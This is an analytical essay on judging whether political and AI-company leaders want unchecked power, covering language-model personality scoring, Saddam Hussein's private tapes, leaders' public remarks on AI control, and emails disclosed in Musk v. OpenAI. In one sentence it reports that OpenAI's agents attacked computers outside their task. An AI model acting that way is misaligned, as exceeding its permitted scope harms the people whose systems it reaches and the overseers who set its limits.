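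Chatterjee and Hambrick studied bold strategy and did not test whether high scorers went on to weaken their boards. A high score on this index is a reason to expect risky acquisitions, but at most weak evidence that a leader wants to concentrate power.

### Language models as raters

Researchers have also started to use language models to score the personalities of politicians and executives. Birkenmaier and Lechner collected interviews, parliamentary speeches and Facebook posts by 46 leading German politicians from 2017 to 2024. They looked for signs of two broad traits, agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along with others). They compared several methods with human coding, and prompting large models such as DeepSeek-V3 worked best.

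They also applied the method to the 2024 American presidential debate. According to Birkenmaier's (2025) summary, Donald Trump signalled more agency and Kamala Harris more communion.

A politician's words depend on both his personality and his strategic self-presentation, and Birkenmaier and Lechner write that nobody can determine how much each contributes to a given statement. This doesn't matter for their purpose, because they want to know what personality voters see. But anyone using the same scores to infer what a politician privately wants would have to separate the two.

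The choice of model also affects the numbers. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, repeated part of the German analysis with 960 combinations of reasonable choices about models, samples and statistics. They left out DeepSeek-V3, the original study's preferred model, because they consider models they cannot run themselves impossible to reproduce. In most combinations, as in the original study, politicians from culturally more liberal parties used more communion language, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the other models. Teuken failed to classify more than half of the text, and across the models such failures were more common for some parties than for others. If an analyst scores two AI executives with a single model, part of the difference between them may come from the model.

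A more basic test is whether a model can infer personality from an ordinary conversation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with American adults who had also filled in a short personality questionnaire; 518 gave usable answers. The highest correlation between a model's scores and people's own answers was .27, for the statement "tends to be lazy". Among the five broad traits, the highest was .25, for conscientiousness. Telling the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate, and transcripts cut to about 1,000 tokens gave higher correlations than full ones.

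Even so, when Zhu and colleagues ran a model three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time. Getting the same answer twice from a chatbot about a leader's transcript therefore shows only that the model is repeatable, and doesn't confirm the answer. The models in this test were small or are now dated, and newer ones may well do better. The participants' own answers are also an imperfect standard, since people don't always describe themselves accurately.

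Results improve when the model can interview the person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, describe a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and scored their personalities, and its scores correlated with standard tests at up to .44. An outsider can't arrange such an interview with a president. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can assist psychological assessment but cannot yet replace validated tests where the stakes are high.

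Another difficulty in studying executives is that the press covers them unevenly. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) builds artificial personas of real chief executives, partly from media material, and compares the personas' answers with those of a human sample. The study had 189 items on one chief executive and only 11 on another. Extensive coverage carries its own risk, because a model has probably been trained on years of commentary about a famous leader. If it recognises him in a transcript, it may reproduce his reputation instead of scoring his words.

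### What strangers notice in three minutes

Most people form an opinion about a leader from the impression they get watching a clip, without using any method. Bassler, Dufner and Denissen (2023), in *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, measured how accurate such impressions are. They filmed 119 former Berlin students, for about three minutes each on average, in what seemed to be a casual chat with an experimenter. Thirty psychology students who did not know them then rated their motives. Ten raters watched the full video, ten heard only the sound and ten saw only the silent pictures.

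When observers had both sound and picture, their average ratings of the power motive correlated at .37 with the filmed people's self-reports (95 percent interval .20 to .51). The correlation was .30 for achievement and .20 for affiliation. For power, it was .17 with sound alone and .18 with pictures alone, and neither was statistically significant. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .37 means that a person the observers placed in the top half for power had about a 62 percent chance of being in the top half by self-report, compared with 50 percent by guessing. These results use the average of ten observers' ratings, which is more reliable than one person's rating.

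Bassler and colleagues measured the implicit power motive by coding picture stories with Winter's system, and found that it had no relationship with the ratings (correlation −.02). They suggest that a friendly chat may have given people little reason to show this motive. They also warn that, because they tested many correlations and did not register their hypotheses in advance, the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

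Observers who saw the full video tended to rate people who seemed to want closeness as less interested in power (the two ratings correlated at −.30). In the filmed people's own reports, the two motives had a slight positive correlation (+.22). The observers seem to have mistakenly treated warmth as a sign that somebody did not want power, which is worrying for anyone judging a charming leader.

The participants also had no reason to hide anything and did not know the conversation was part of the study, whereas a chief executive on stage has had media training and knows who is watching.

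### Whether the methods agree about the same leader

Different methods of measuring the power motive often rank the same people differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Among the people Bassler and colleagues filmed, the correlation between the self-reported power motive and the implicit one was only .04. In Stewart's Zimbabwean columns, power imagery did not correlate significantly with Hermann's measure of need for power, although both scores came from the same texts.

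Many psychologists expect the first result because they think the motives people describe are distinct from the motives they reveal in stories. That is a reasonable defence of both measures, but it means an analyst can't use one to check the other. The second result is harder to excuse, since Hermann's categories for need for power closely resemble Winter's.

In 1991 Winter, Hermann, Walker and the psychiatrist Walter Weintraub published a joint study of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, each using their own method. Together they described the two leaders more fully than any one of them could have alone. But the methods mostly covered different things (motives, traits, beliefs and habits of speech), so there were few points on which their results could contradict each other.

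Expert ratings of Trump and the computer analysis of his debate both describe a forceful man who puts little effort into seeming agreeable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are based on his public performance. If he exaggerates his forcefulness for an audience, both will overstate it.

When the methods disagree, an analyst who already distrusts a leader can easily find one that gives a high score. The best protection is to choose the method, the texts and the comparison group before scoring, and to publish the result whatever it is.

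## Public statements and whether leaders mean them

Scoring a leader's speeches makes sense only if his public words are connected to what he thinks. Some psychologists expect people to express much the same beliefs to every audience. Others expect speakers to adjust the beliefs they express to suit their listeners, which is called strategic self-presentation or impression management. The most direct test is to compare a leader's public statements with his private ones, but few leaders leave private recordings that outsiders can study.

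### Saddam Hussein in public and behind closed doors

Saddam Hussein left thousands of recordings, which American forces captured after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He recorded meetings to keep track of what his ministers had promised, and in January 1981, after a confusing series of calls with his generals, he ordered that all telephone calls be recorded too.

Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh (2014) compared 58,000 words of Saddam Hussein's private transcripts with 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews from 1977 to 2000, all on international affairs. They used software to score both sets on four markers. Two were Hermann's measures of conceptual complexity and belief in control over events. The other two came from operational code analysis, and measure how friendly or hostile a speaker makes his own side and other people look. The software compares the number of verbs for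 friendly acts with the number for hostile ones. If a speaker described 70 friendly acts and 30 hostile ones by his own side, the score would be 0.40, and if most were hostile it would be below zero.

| Marker | Average of 110 world leaders (standard deviation) | Saddam in private | Saddam in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in control over events | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Conceptual complexity | 0.65 (0.04) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
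| Friendliness of other people's actions | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Friendliness of his own side's actions | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Saddam Hussein described a hostile world and a combative Iraq both in public and to his colleagues. The main difference was that he spoke in more absolute terms in public.

Dyson and Raleigh repeated the comparison for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made 16 pairs of scores. In 13 pairs, the public and private scores were on the same side of the world leaders' average. They also counted 13 pairs in which the two scores differed by no more than one standard deviation, although the scores they printed give 12. They concluded that outsiders can infer private beliefs from public speech.

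This is encouraging, but three of the four largest gaps between Saddam's public and private statements are about the United States. When he talked about dealing with the Americans, the score for his own side's actions was −0.14 with colleagues and 0.37 in public, more than three standard deviations friendlier. Apart from complexity, Dyson and Raleigh call the differences on the United States ones of degree rather than kind, and the private sample on that subject is only about 7,000 words. Still, a leader has the most reason to mislead people about his side's intentions towards a powerful enemy, which is also what the enemy most needs to know. Someone who wanted unchecked control would have a similar reason to mislead people about his intentions towards a court or a board.

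Dyson and Raleigh add that Saddam may also have been performing for his advisers. They suggest that finding a more private Saddam might require diaries or similarly intimate material, and they warn that knowing a leader's worldview is far from enough to predict a particular act.

They also left out what Hussein said about governing Iraq. In the 1970s he gave speeches on democracy, which Iraq's Ministry of Information and Culture distributed and which were later republished in his *On Democracy*. The speeches were a badly misleading guide to how he would rule. What he said about religion in public also differed from what he said in private. According to Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?*, his party still insisted on secularism in public life in 1986, while at a closed meeting its leaders discussed his wish to open a dialogue with the Muslim Brotherhood.

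A writer in Middle East Quarterly asks whether politicians' public statements or private remarks predict policy better, and notes that this is a separate question from what they truly believe. A leader may privately doubt a slogan and still act on it because his supporters expect him to. An analyst estimating what an AI executive will do next year might therefore learn more from the executive's promises to investors than from what the executive sincerely tells a friend.

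### Kennedy and other recorded leaders

John F. Kennedy secretly taped his advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour, because almost nobody else in the room knew about them. But Kennedy did know, so the tapes are better evidence about his advisers than about him. Gregory Marfleet (2000) compared these private discussions with Kennedy's public statements and found evidence of private belligerence early in the crisis. Dyson and Raleigh, however, cite a 2009 study by Jonathan Renshon to support the view that public and private beliefs match.

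Researchers have done more work on integrative complexity, which coders score from 1 to 7. A passage with only one point of view scores 1, a passage that recognises two distinct points of view scores 3, and higher scores require the speaker to connect them. Peter Suedfeld and his co-authors reviewed this research in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), a handbook edited by Jerrold Post. Two studies found the difference between public and private statements that impression management predicts, and three did not.

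One of the two studies covered Kennedy's inner circle during the missile crisis. Complexity scores rose while the group weighed its options, then fell as the options ran out. They did not fall for the Kennedy brothers, the only members who knew of a secret agreement to trade the Soviet missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey. The scores seem to have reflected something about the brothers' actual situation, even though the brothers were hiding it from their colleagues.

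Suedfeld and his co-authors also point to cases where leaders failed to give the impression that would have served them best. A government planning a surprise attack should want to sound thoughtful and open to compromise, but the complexity of its statements usually drops before the attack. This suggests that leaders do not fully control how they sound. Suedfeld and his co-authors admit that a determined sceptic could answer that these leaders wanted to look immovable. If the sceptic also said that important people write even their diaries for future readers, no evidence could prove him wrong.

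### Speechwriters and spontaneous answers

If an aide wrote a speech, its score may reflect the aide rather than the leader. Winter replies in the same handbook that leaders choose their speechwriters, that good speechwriters imitate their clients, and that leaders rework drafts of important speeches. Kennedy wrote out a late draft of his inaugural address by hand and added power, achievement or affiliation imagery that was not in Theodore Sorensen's typescript. Suedfeld and colleagues report that studies scoring the same leader's personal letters and public statements found no significant difference in complexity.

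Leaders vary a lot in how much of their own speeches they write. Václav Havel wrote his own, while officials usually write those of Japanese prime ministers. An analyst can sometimes find out who wrote what. For example, in an interview in the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, Aram Bakshian, who managed Ronald Reagan's speechwriters, describes Reagan's part in writing his speeches.

Winter also argues that it may not matter who wrote a prepared text, because people respond to it as the leader's words, and its scores are useful if they predict what the leader does. This reasoning works less well for inferring what one person wants than for forecasting a government's behaviour, since a successor who kept the same speechwriters might get similar scores.

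Interviews reduce this problem, and Hermann grades them by how spontaneous they are. The least spontaneous are those where the leader summons reporters to present a plan, or picks from questions they submitted beforehand. The most spontaneous are encounters the leader did not expect, such as reporters catching him as he gets off a plane, and recordings of meetings with advisers. A long podcast with a friendly host is probably less spontaneous than its relaxed tone suggests. Winter warns that interviews that seem spontaneous are often carefully prepared, or even scripted.

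People also score higher on complexity when they write than when they speak, and when they have had time to plan. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publishes long essays, while Donald Trump writes short social media posts, so comparing their scores would partly measure the difference between essays and posts.

### Heads of state on who should control AI

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that artificial intelligence was the future of all humankind. He added: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." People often quote this as a confession of ambition. But he went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. A president who feared American domination could easily have said the same, and so could one who wanted to dominate others. Trump made a similar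 claim nine years later when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Putin's remark cost him nothing, and events have not tested his promise to share, because Russia has not taken the lead. (Researchers do use his public words for broader questions: Dyson (2017) used his speeches and interviews to profile his beliefs about the world.)

Xi Jinping told the G20 summit in November 2024 that AI should not be "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China similarly defended every country's right to develop AI and said that AI should stay under human control. Almost any country trying to catch up with the United States would object to an American monopoly, so these statements are little evidence of Xi's own ambitions. They also concern power between countries, and a leader could sincerely oppose a foreign monopoly while wanting complete control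 at home. Within China, rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Chinese newspapers are even weaker evidence. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A state newspaper would probably have written this whatever Xi privately wanted.

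Trump's reply to the same essay is harder to dismiss as routine. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (reported in Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Many presidents who wanted to beat China would have opposed new rules, but few leaders of democracies would have named a person as the only check needed, so his reply is some evidence that he prefers personal control.

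How much Trump's boast reveals about his ambitions depends on how literally he meant it. He often boasts about his abilities, which makes this boast less surprising whatever he wants. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) also quotes him saying that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If that was his point, he was defending existing law, which courts can review, against calls for new laws. The post made no specific promise, so it is hard to say what conduct would contradict it. His response to a bill limiting the president's own use of AI would reveal more.

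### Company leaders on who should control AI

Mark Zuckerberg published a letter in July 2025 promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone and "putting this power in people's hands". Any company that sells to consumers could say this, and it is good advertising. He had taken a position that was easier to check in July 2024, when he argued for releasing AI models openly, partly so that a few companies would not hold all the power. In the 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, for safety reasons. The two texts don't show whether safety or competition changed his mind. Neither text includes a proposal to limit his control of Meta, which he holds through super-voting shares.

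Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more specific claim in June 2023. At a Bloomberg conference he said that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and added, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." The board already had that power, so he gave up little by mentioning it, and an executive who expected to survive any challenge could have said the same. Five months later the board did fire him, but he was back within days. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that this made it harder for him to say that the board could simply fire him.

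Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. This is weak evidence of his motives, because most people would sympathise with it, including many executives who want to keep making those decisions themselves. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), offers more to test. It argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

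He proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

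Critics doubted that this went against his interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cited the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei anticipated this charge in his essay, writing that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and had tried to put "prudence over profit".

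The critics are right that a speed limit for everyone hurts the leading company less, because it also slows the companies behind it. But this mainly concerns Anthropic's market position. Even if the proposal would make Anthropic money, that would not show that Amodei wants unchecked control, because a leader could profit from regulation and still accept being overruled.

The proposal for embedded evaluators is the essay's best evidence on whether Amodei means what he says. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for a law, and someone planning to build hidden loyalties into AI systems would not want outsiders watching how the company trains them. The commitment is less reassuring if Anthropic can choose the evaluators, dismiss them and stop them publishing, because it would then constrain the company little. The essay's other two steps need governments or rival companies to act, so Amodei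 could fail to deliver them without breaking his word.

Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI, and within 48 hours the heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had also endorsed the essay. Their support makes the proposal more likely to happen, but an outsider can't tell from these endorsements which of the leaders would give up power. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. This is Anthropic's own account, and a report by the evaluators would be stronger evidence that it had kept its promise.

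### What makes a statement informative

A statement is closer to a costly signal if making it goes against the leader's interests. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how states judge each other's intentions, gives a country cutting its own military forces as an example of such a signal. Statements rarely harm the speaker as much, but they can still be awkward to make. Elon Musk has publicly tied his willingness to build robots at Tesla to his share of the votes there, a subject that a leader who mainly wanted to look harmless would have avoided.

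Statements are also better evidence of a leader's intentions if they were made before the stakes were visible. The emails OpenAI's founders wrote between 2015 and 2018 are interesting for this reason, since few people were then watching what they thought about controlling AI. But early statements may be sincere and out of date, because a founder who disclaimed power at a company of 20 people had not yet faced much temptation.

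A promise should be specific enough that outsiders can tell when the leader breaks it. Take the invented group of 1,000 leaders again, 100 of whom want unchecked control. Suppose that 30 of those 100 promise to let an outside body publish its findings about their company, as do 540 of the other 900. Hearing the promise lowers the chance that a leader is ambitious from 10 percent to about 5 percent. Now suppose the findings are embarrassing, and publication is blocked by 70 percent of the ambitious leaders who made the promise and 10 percent of the others who did. Then 21 ambitious leaders and 54 unambitious ones break the promise. The chance that a leader is ambitious is now 28 percent for those who broke it and just under 2 percent for those who kept it. Most of what we learn comes from seeing whether leaders keep the promise, which outsiders can't do when the promise is as vague as benefiting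 humanity.

A leader who makes a promise in public can face what political scientists call audience costs, meaning that his own supporters punish him if he backs down. These costs are small if his supporters don't care about the promise or never hear that he broke it.

Finally, an analyst should check whether the leader says the same thing to different audiences. A leader who tells senators he wants binding oversight but tells investors it will never slow the company down has misled at least one group. Consistency over time is useful too, but an honest person can change his mind. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the right place to start was a law requiring every leading AI company to be transparent. By September he wanted companies to slow down. He announced the change and gave reasons that others could examine: AI was speeding up its own development, and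 OpenAI's agents had attacked computers outside their task. An announced change is less suspicious than a concealed one, though Altman or Musk could have given the same reasons with different motives.

### How a leader could defeat the scoring

The scoring rules are public, so a leader could tailor speeches to them. Suppose a draft speech contains the sentence "We will force every laboratory to accept inspectors." Coders would count it as power imagery, and under Hermann's rules "force" would raise the score for need for power. A speechwriter could change it to "Inspectors could perhaps begin work at every laboratory once the rules apply." The policy is the same, but the forceful verb is gone, and "perhaps" makes the speaker look more complex. The speechwriter could run each draft through scoring software and keep rewriting until it got the desired scores.

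Leaders can do some of this without knowing the rules. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that they may simplify their statements to signal firmness, or complicate them to seem reasonable and willing to listen. A leader could also rehearse an answer and arrange for a reporter to catch him in a corridor with the question, or write a modest memo in the hope that it will leak.

Keeping this up in every unscripted answer for years is much harder. An analyst can make it harder still by scoring interviews from before the leader was famous and by looking for a sudden change in style after he hired new advisers. Politicians also have a reason not to flatten their language, because voters often like a fighter. But none of the comparisons of public and private speech described here involved a leader who had been coached to beat the scoring, so the agreement Dyson and Raleigh found may not hold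 for a coached leader.

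## Emails, diaries and testimony disclosed in lawsuits

Researchers can study Saddam Hussein's private conversations because an army captured the tapes. For company leaders, the nearest equivalent to that capture is usually a lawsuit. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The lawyers then file those that help their client, and the public can read many of them.

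A lot of this material came out in Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't get control of it. Jury selection began on 27 April 2026 and the trial lasted three weeks.

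The legal claims concerned a charity and its money. But the founders had also argued about who would control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their emails about this are useful because the founders directly discuss each other's wish for power.

### What the founders wrote about control

At first the founders worried about other people controlling AGI. In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five board members would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Making these decisions for everyone would have given the five enormous power, although any four could have outvoted the fifth.

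The founders especially feared Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Their emails record what they feared about him and are not evidence of what he wanted.

By the summer of 2017 they had realised that they would need far more computing power than they first expected. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. He, Brockman, Altman and Musk began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) later published emails and texts from these talks, in which Musk asked for three things:

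| What Musk wanted | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60 percent of the shares | A text to Brockman from Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, who wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" |
| Initial control of the board | Musk's own email of 13 September 2017 |
| The post of chief executive | An email of 20 September in which Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk of what he had told them |

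Only the request about the board is in Musk's own words. He wanted to appoint four of the seven directors, while the common shareholders (in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman) would elect the other three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people. With 16 directors, his four would have had 25 percent of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

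However, Musk's email also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could have blocked a newcomer. If Musk had appointed his four directors and they had done as he wished, they could have kept their majority for as long as he wanted by blocking new members.

A week later, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had told them he hated being a chief executive but needed to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared he would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended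 at the time.

They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and that "your stated reasons have changed". They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it was connected to his political goals. These questions came from colleagues who were unsure of his motives, so they are only weak evidence that he wanted unchecked control. In the same email, they praised him as a genuine counterbalance to Musk who had stood his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had not.

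Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them to start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but didn't answer the questions about his motives. He may have answered them in person, since Sutskever and Brockman had asked all four to meet that day.

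Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and the next month he left the board. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and says it offered Musk shares several times, which he declined. We can't infer much from his refusal about whether he wanted control, because a minority stake would not have given him any.

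### Brockman's notes about money

Brockman kept private notes during these negotiations, which Musk's lawyers obtained through discovery. PC Gamer quotes an unsigned document from August 2017 that appears to be his. The writer asked, "What will take me to $1B?" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. At the trial, Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

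If Brockman wrote the August document, he clearly thought about getting rich, but he may have been willing to give up control for money. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They now offered to give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". People who mainly wanted unchecked control would have been unlikely to concede it for shares, although an offer made in a negotiation commits them to little until the other side accepts it.

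In August 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that he was thinking of taking no equity in the for-profit arm, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is better evidence about greed than about power, because a chief executive can run a company without owning any of it.

### What the court decided

The court decided only that Musk had sued too late. Nine jurors unanimously agreed on this on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

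Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, and November 2021 for a third claim. Musk argued that he hadn't understood the full extent of the change until 2023. The jurors sided with OpenAI, which said he should have known much earlier.

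Jurors first had to decide whether each claim had been filed too late. They decided that the claims had been, and could then skip the questions of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or anyone had unjustly enriched himself. So neither the jury nor the judge made a finding about anyone's motives. Even a ruling on the skipped questions would have been about promises and money, and would not have settled whether Musk or Altman wanted to control AGI.

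In March 2025, before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that Musk was likely to win (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, 2025). She considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He normally can't do this until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims are still pending. On 19 May he therefore asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. The judge had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal by the time of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law-firm note that follows the case into August 2026. On 1 July she appointed another federal judge to mediate the remaining claims, MLex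 (2026) reported. (Musk's company xAI did give notice of an appeal against OpenAI in July, but in a separate case about trade secrets, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, explains.)

### Why private documents can be better evidence than speeches

Brockman wrote his November 2017 notes more than six years before Musk sued, when he had no jury to persuade and little reason to explain himself to strangers.

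Private negotiations also force people to be specific. A leader can tell the public that AGI should belong to everyone without mentioning the board, but Musk had to ask for the four directors he wanted. A leader who hides what he wants from the people who must agree to it may not get it, so his requests to them are usually better evidence of his ambitions than his promises to a public that has no say.

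Private messages are not necessarily sincere. OpenAI's founders were trying to persuade each other, and Musk had an obvious reason to describe his control as temporary. Private messages can also be carefully drafted. In October 2022, Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. Texts that OpenAI published show that Altman first sent a draft of his reply, which began "I agree this feels bad", to an adviser who had recommended not answering immediately.

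### How a lawsuit distorts the record

*Selection.* Lawyers search through thousands of messages for the few that hurt the other side most. Imagine that one in 2,000 messages by an unambitious leader contains a sentence that sounds power-hungry, and one in 400 by an ambitious leader. If we picked a message at random and found such a sentence, the likelihood ratio would be 5. But suppose each leader wrote 5,000 messages and a lawyer read them all. The lawyer would find at least one such sentence for almost every ambitious leader, and for about 92 percent of the unambitious ones. The likelihood ratio is now only about 1.09, and the chance that the leader is ambitious rises from 10 percent to about 11. (These numbers are invented, and assume that each message is independent of the rest.)

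We would learn more from the total number of such messages. In this example, an ambitious leader would write 12 or 13 on average, and an unambitious leader would write two or three. But outsiders who see only the exhibits can't count them.

Selective quotation can also change what a sentence means. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published a longer extract from the notes of the call they were quoting, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a for-profit corporation. The shortened quotation omits that he was discussing a for-profit, though he did want to keep the philanthropic purpose and said that the nonprofit should continue in some form.

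OpenAI had its own reasons for choosing which emails to publish, and its selection supports its account of why the talks failed. It also redacted parts of the emails. A reader who relied only on OpenAI's posts would learn a lot about Musk's demands but much less about Altman's.

Much of the 2017 negotiation happened in calls and meetings, so the emails contain only part of it. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that Musk had said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before, and that he had talked about his children controlling AGI. It published no 2017 document with these claims. They may be accurate, but they are the recollections of people he was suing and deserve less weight than an email he wrote himself.

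Each side learned about the other partly through Zilis. In 2017 she told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would insist on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody could have absolute control of AGI. She later joined OpenAI's board and also had a personal relationship with Musk. In a pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called that relationship highly relevant to her credibility and to her role as a conduit between the two sides. Her messages are good evidence that the founders discussed control, but weaker evidence of exactly what any of them said.

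An executive who expects a lawsuit may put reassuring statements in writing and discuss anything awkward by phone. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He may have had an ordinary reason, such as keeping plans from competitors, and nothing suggests that he was thinking of a court. Still, the written record is missing part of a conversation that OpenAI and Musk later fought over. As AI executives get used to being sued, their emails will probably become less candid than those from 2017.

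PC Gamer quotes an exhibit, filed in January 2026, whose writer wanted to become "kings of this industry" and added, "I want it." The exhibit has no date. The reporter guessed that it was from about 2018 and named an author without explaining how he knew. The quote sounds like an unusually frank admission of ambition, though being "king" of an industry could just mean beating competitors. The exhibit should not affect a judgement about any particular person until somebody establishes who wrote it, to whom and when.

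Witnesses testify under oath and face hostile questions, so a false statement is riskier than it would be in a speech. But the case also shapes what they say. When OpenAI's founders testified in 2026, they were recalling events from almost nine years earlier and had prepared with lawyers, and Musk was asking for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Musk told the jury the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity." Altman testified that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are."

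Both statements are what we would expect each man to say in court, whatever he really wanted. The 2017 "Honest Thoughts" email is stronger evidence for Altman's account than his testimony is. In it, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Altman had resisted Musk over control, but they also questioned Altman's motives, so they were unlikely to be flattering him. Altman may have resisted because he opposed control by any one person, or because he wanted to run the company himself.

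(The trial also included testimony about the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, for which Sutskever had prepared memos.)

### Testing an exhibit that hurt Musk

Musk's email of 13 September 2017 does well on several of these tests. We know who wrote it, when, and to whom, and he wrote it long before the lawsuit. OpenAI printed the body of the email, but its own summary shortened a quotation in OpenAI's favour, much as Musk's lawyers did. The summary quoted Musk saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and left out the words that followed, "but this will change quickly". The message from Sutskever that Musk was answering is missing, so we can't tell whether Sutskever had invited some of these terms.

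The full email is mixed evidence. Musk wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose." Someone determined to escape every check would be less likely to write this. But the rule for adding directors would have let him prevent the board from growing, which makes his promise to lose control much less reassuring. He may not have intended this, since he sent the email after midnight, said he was "super tired", and described the terms as only approximately right.

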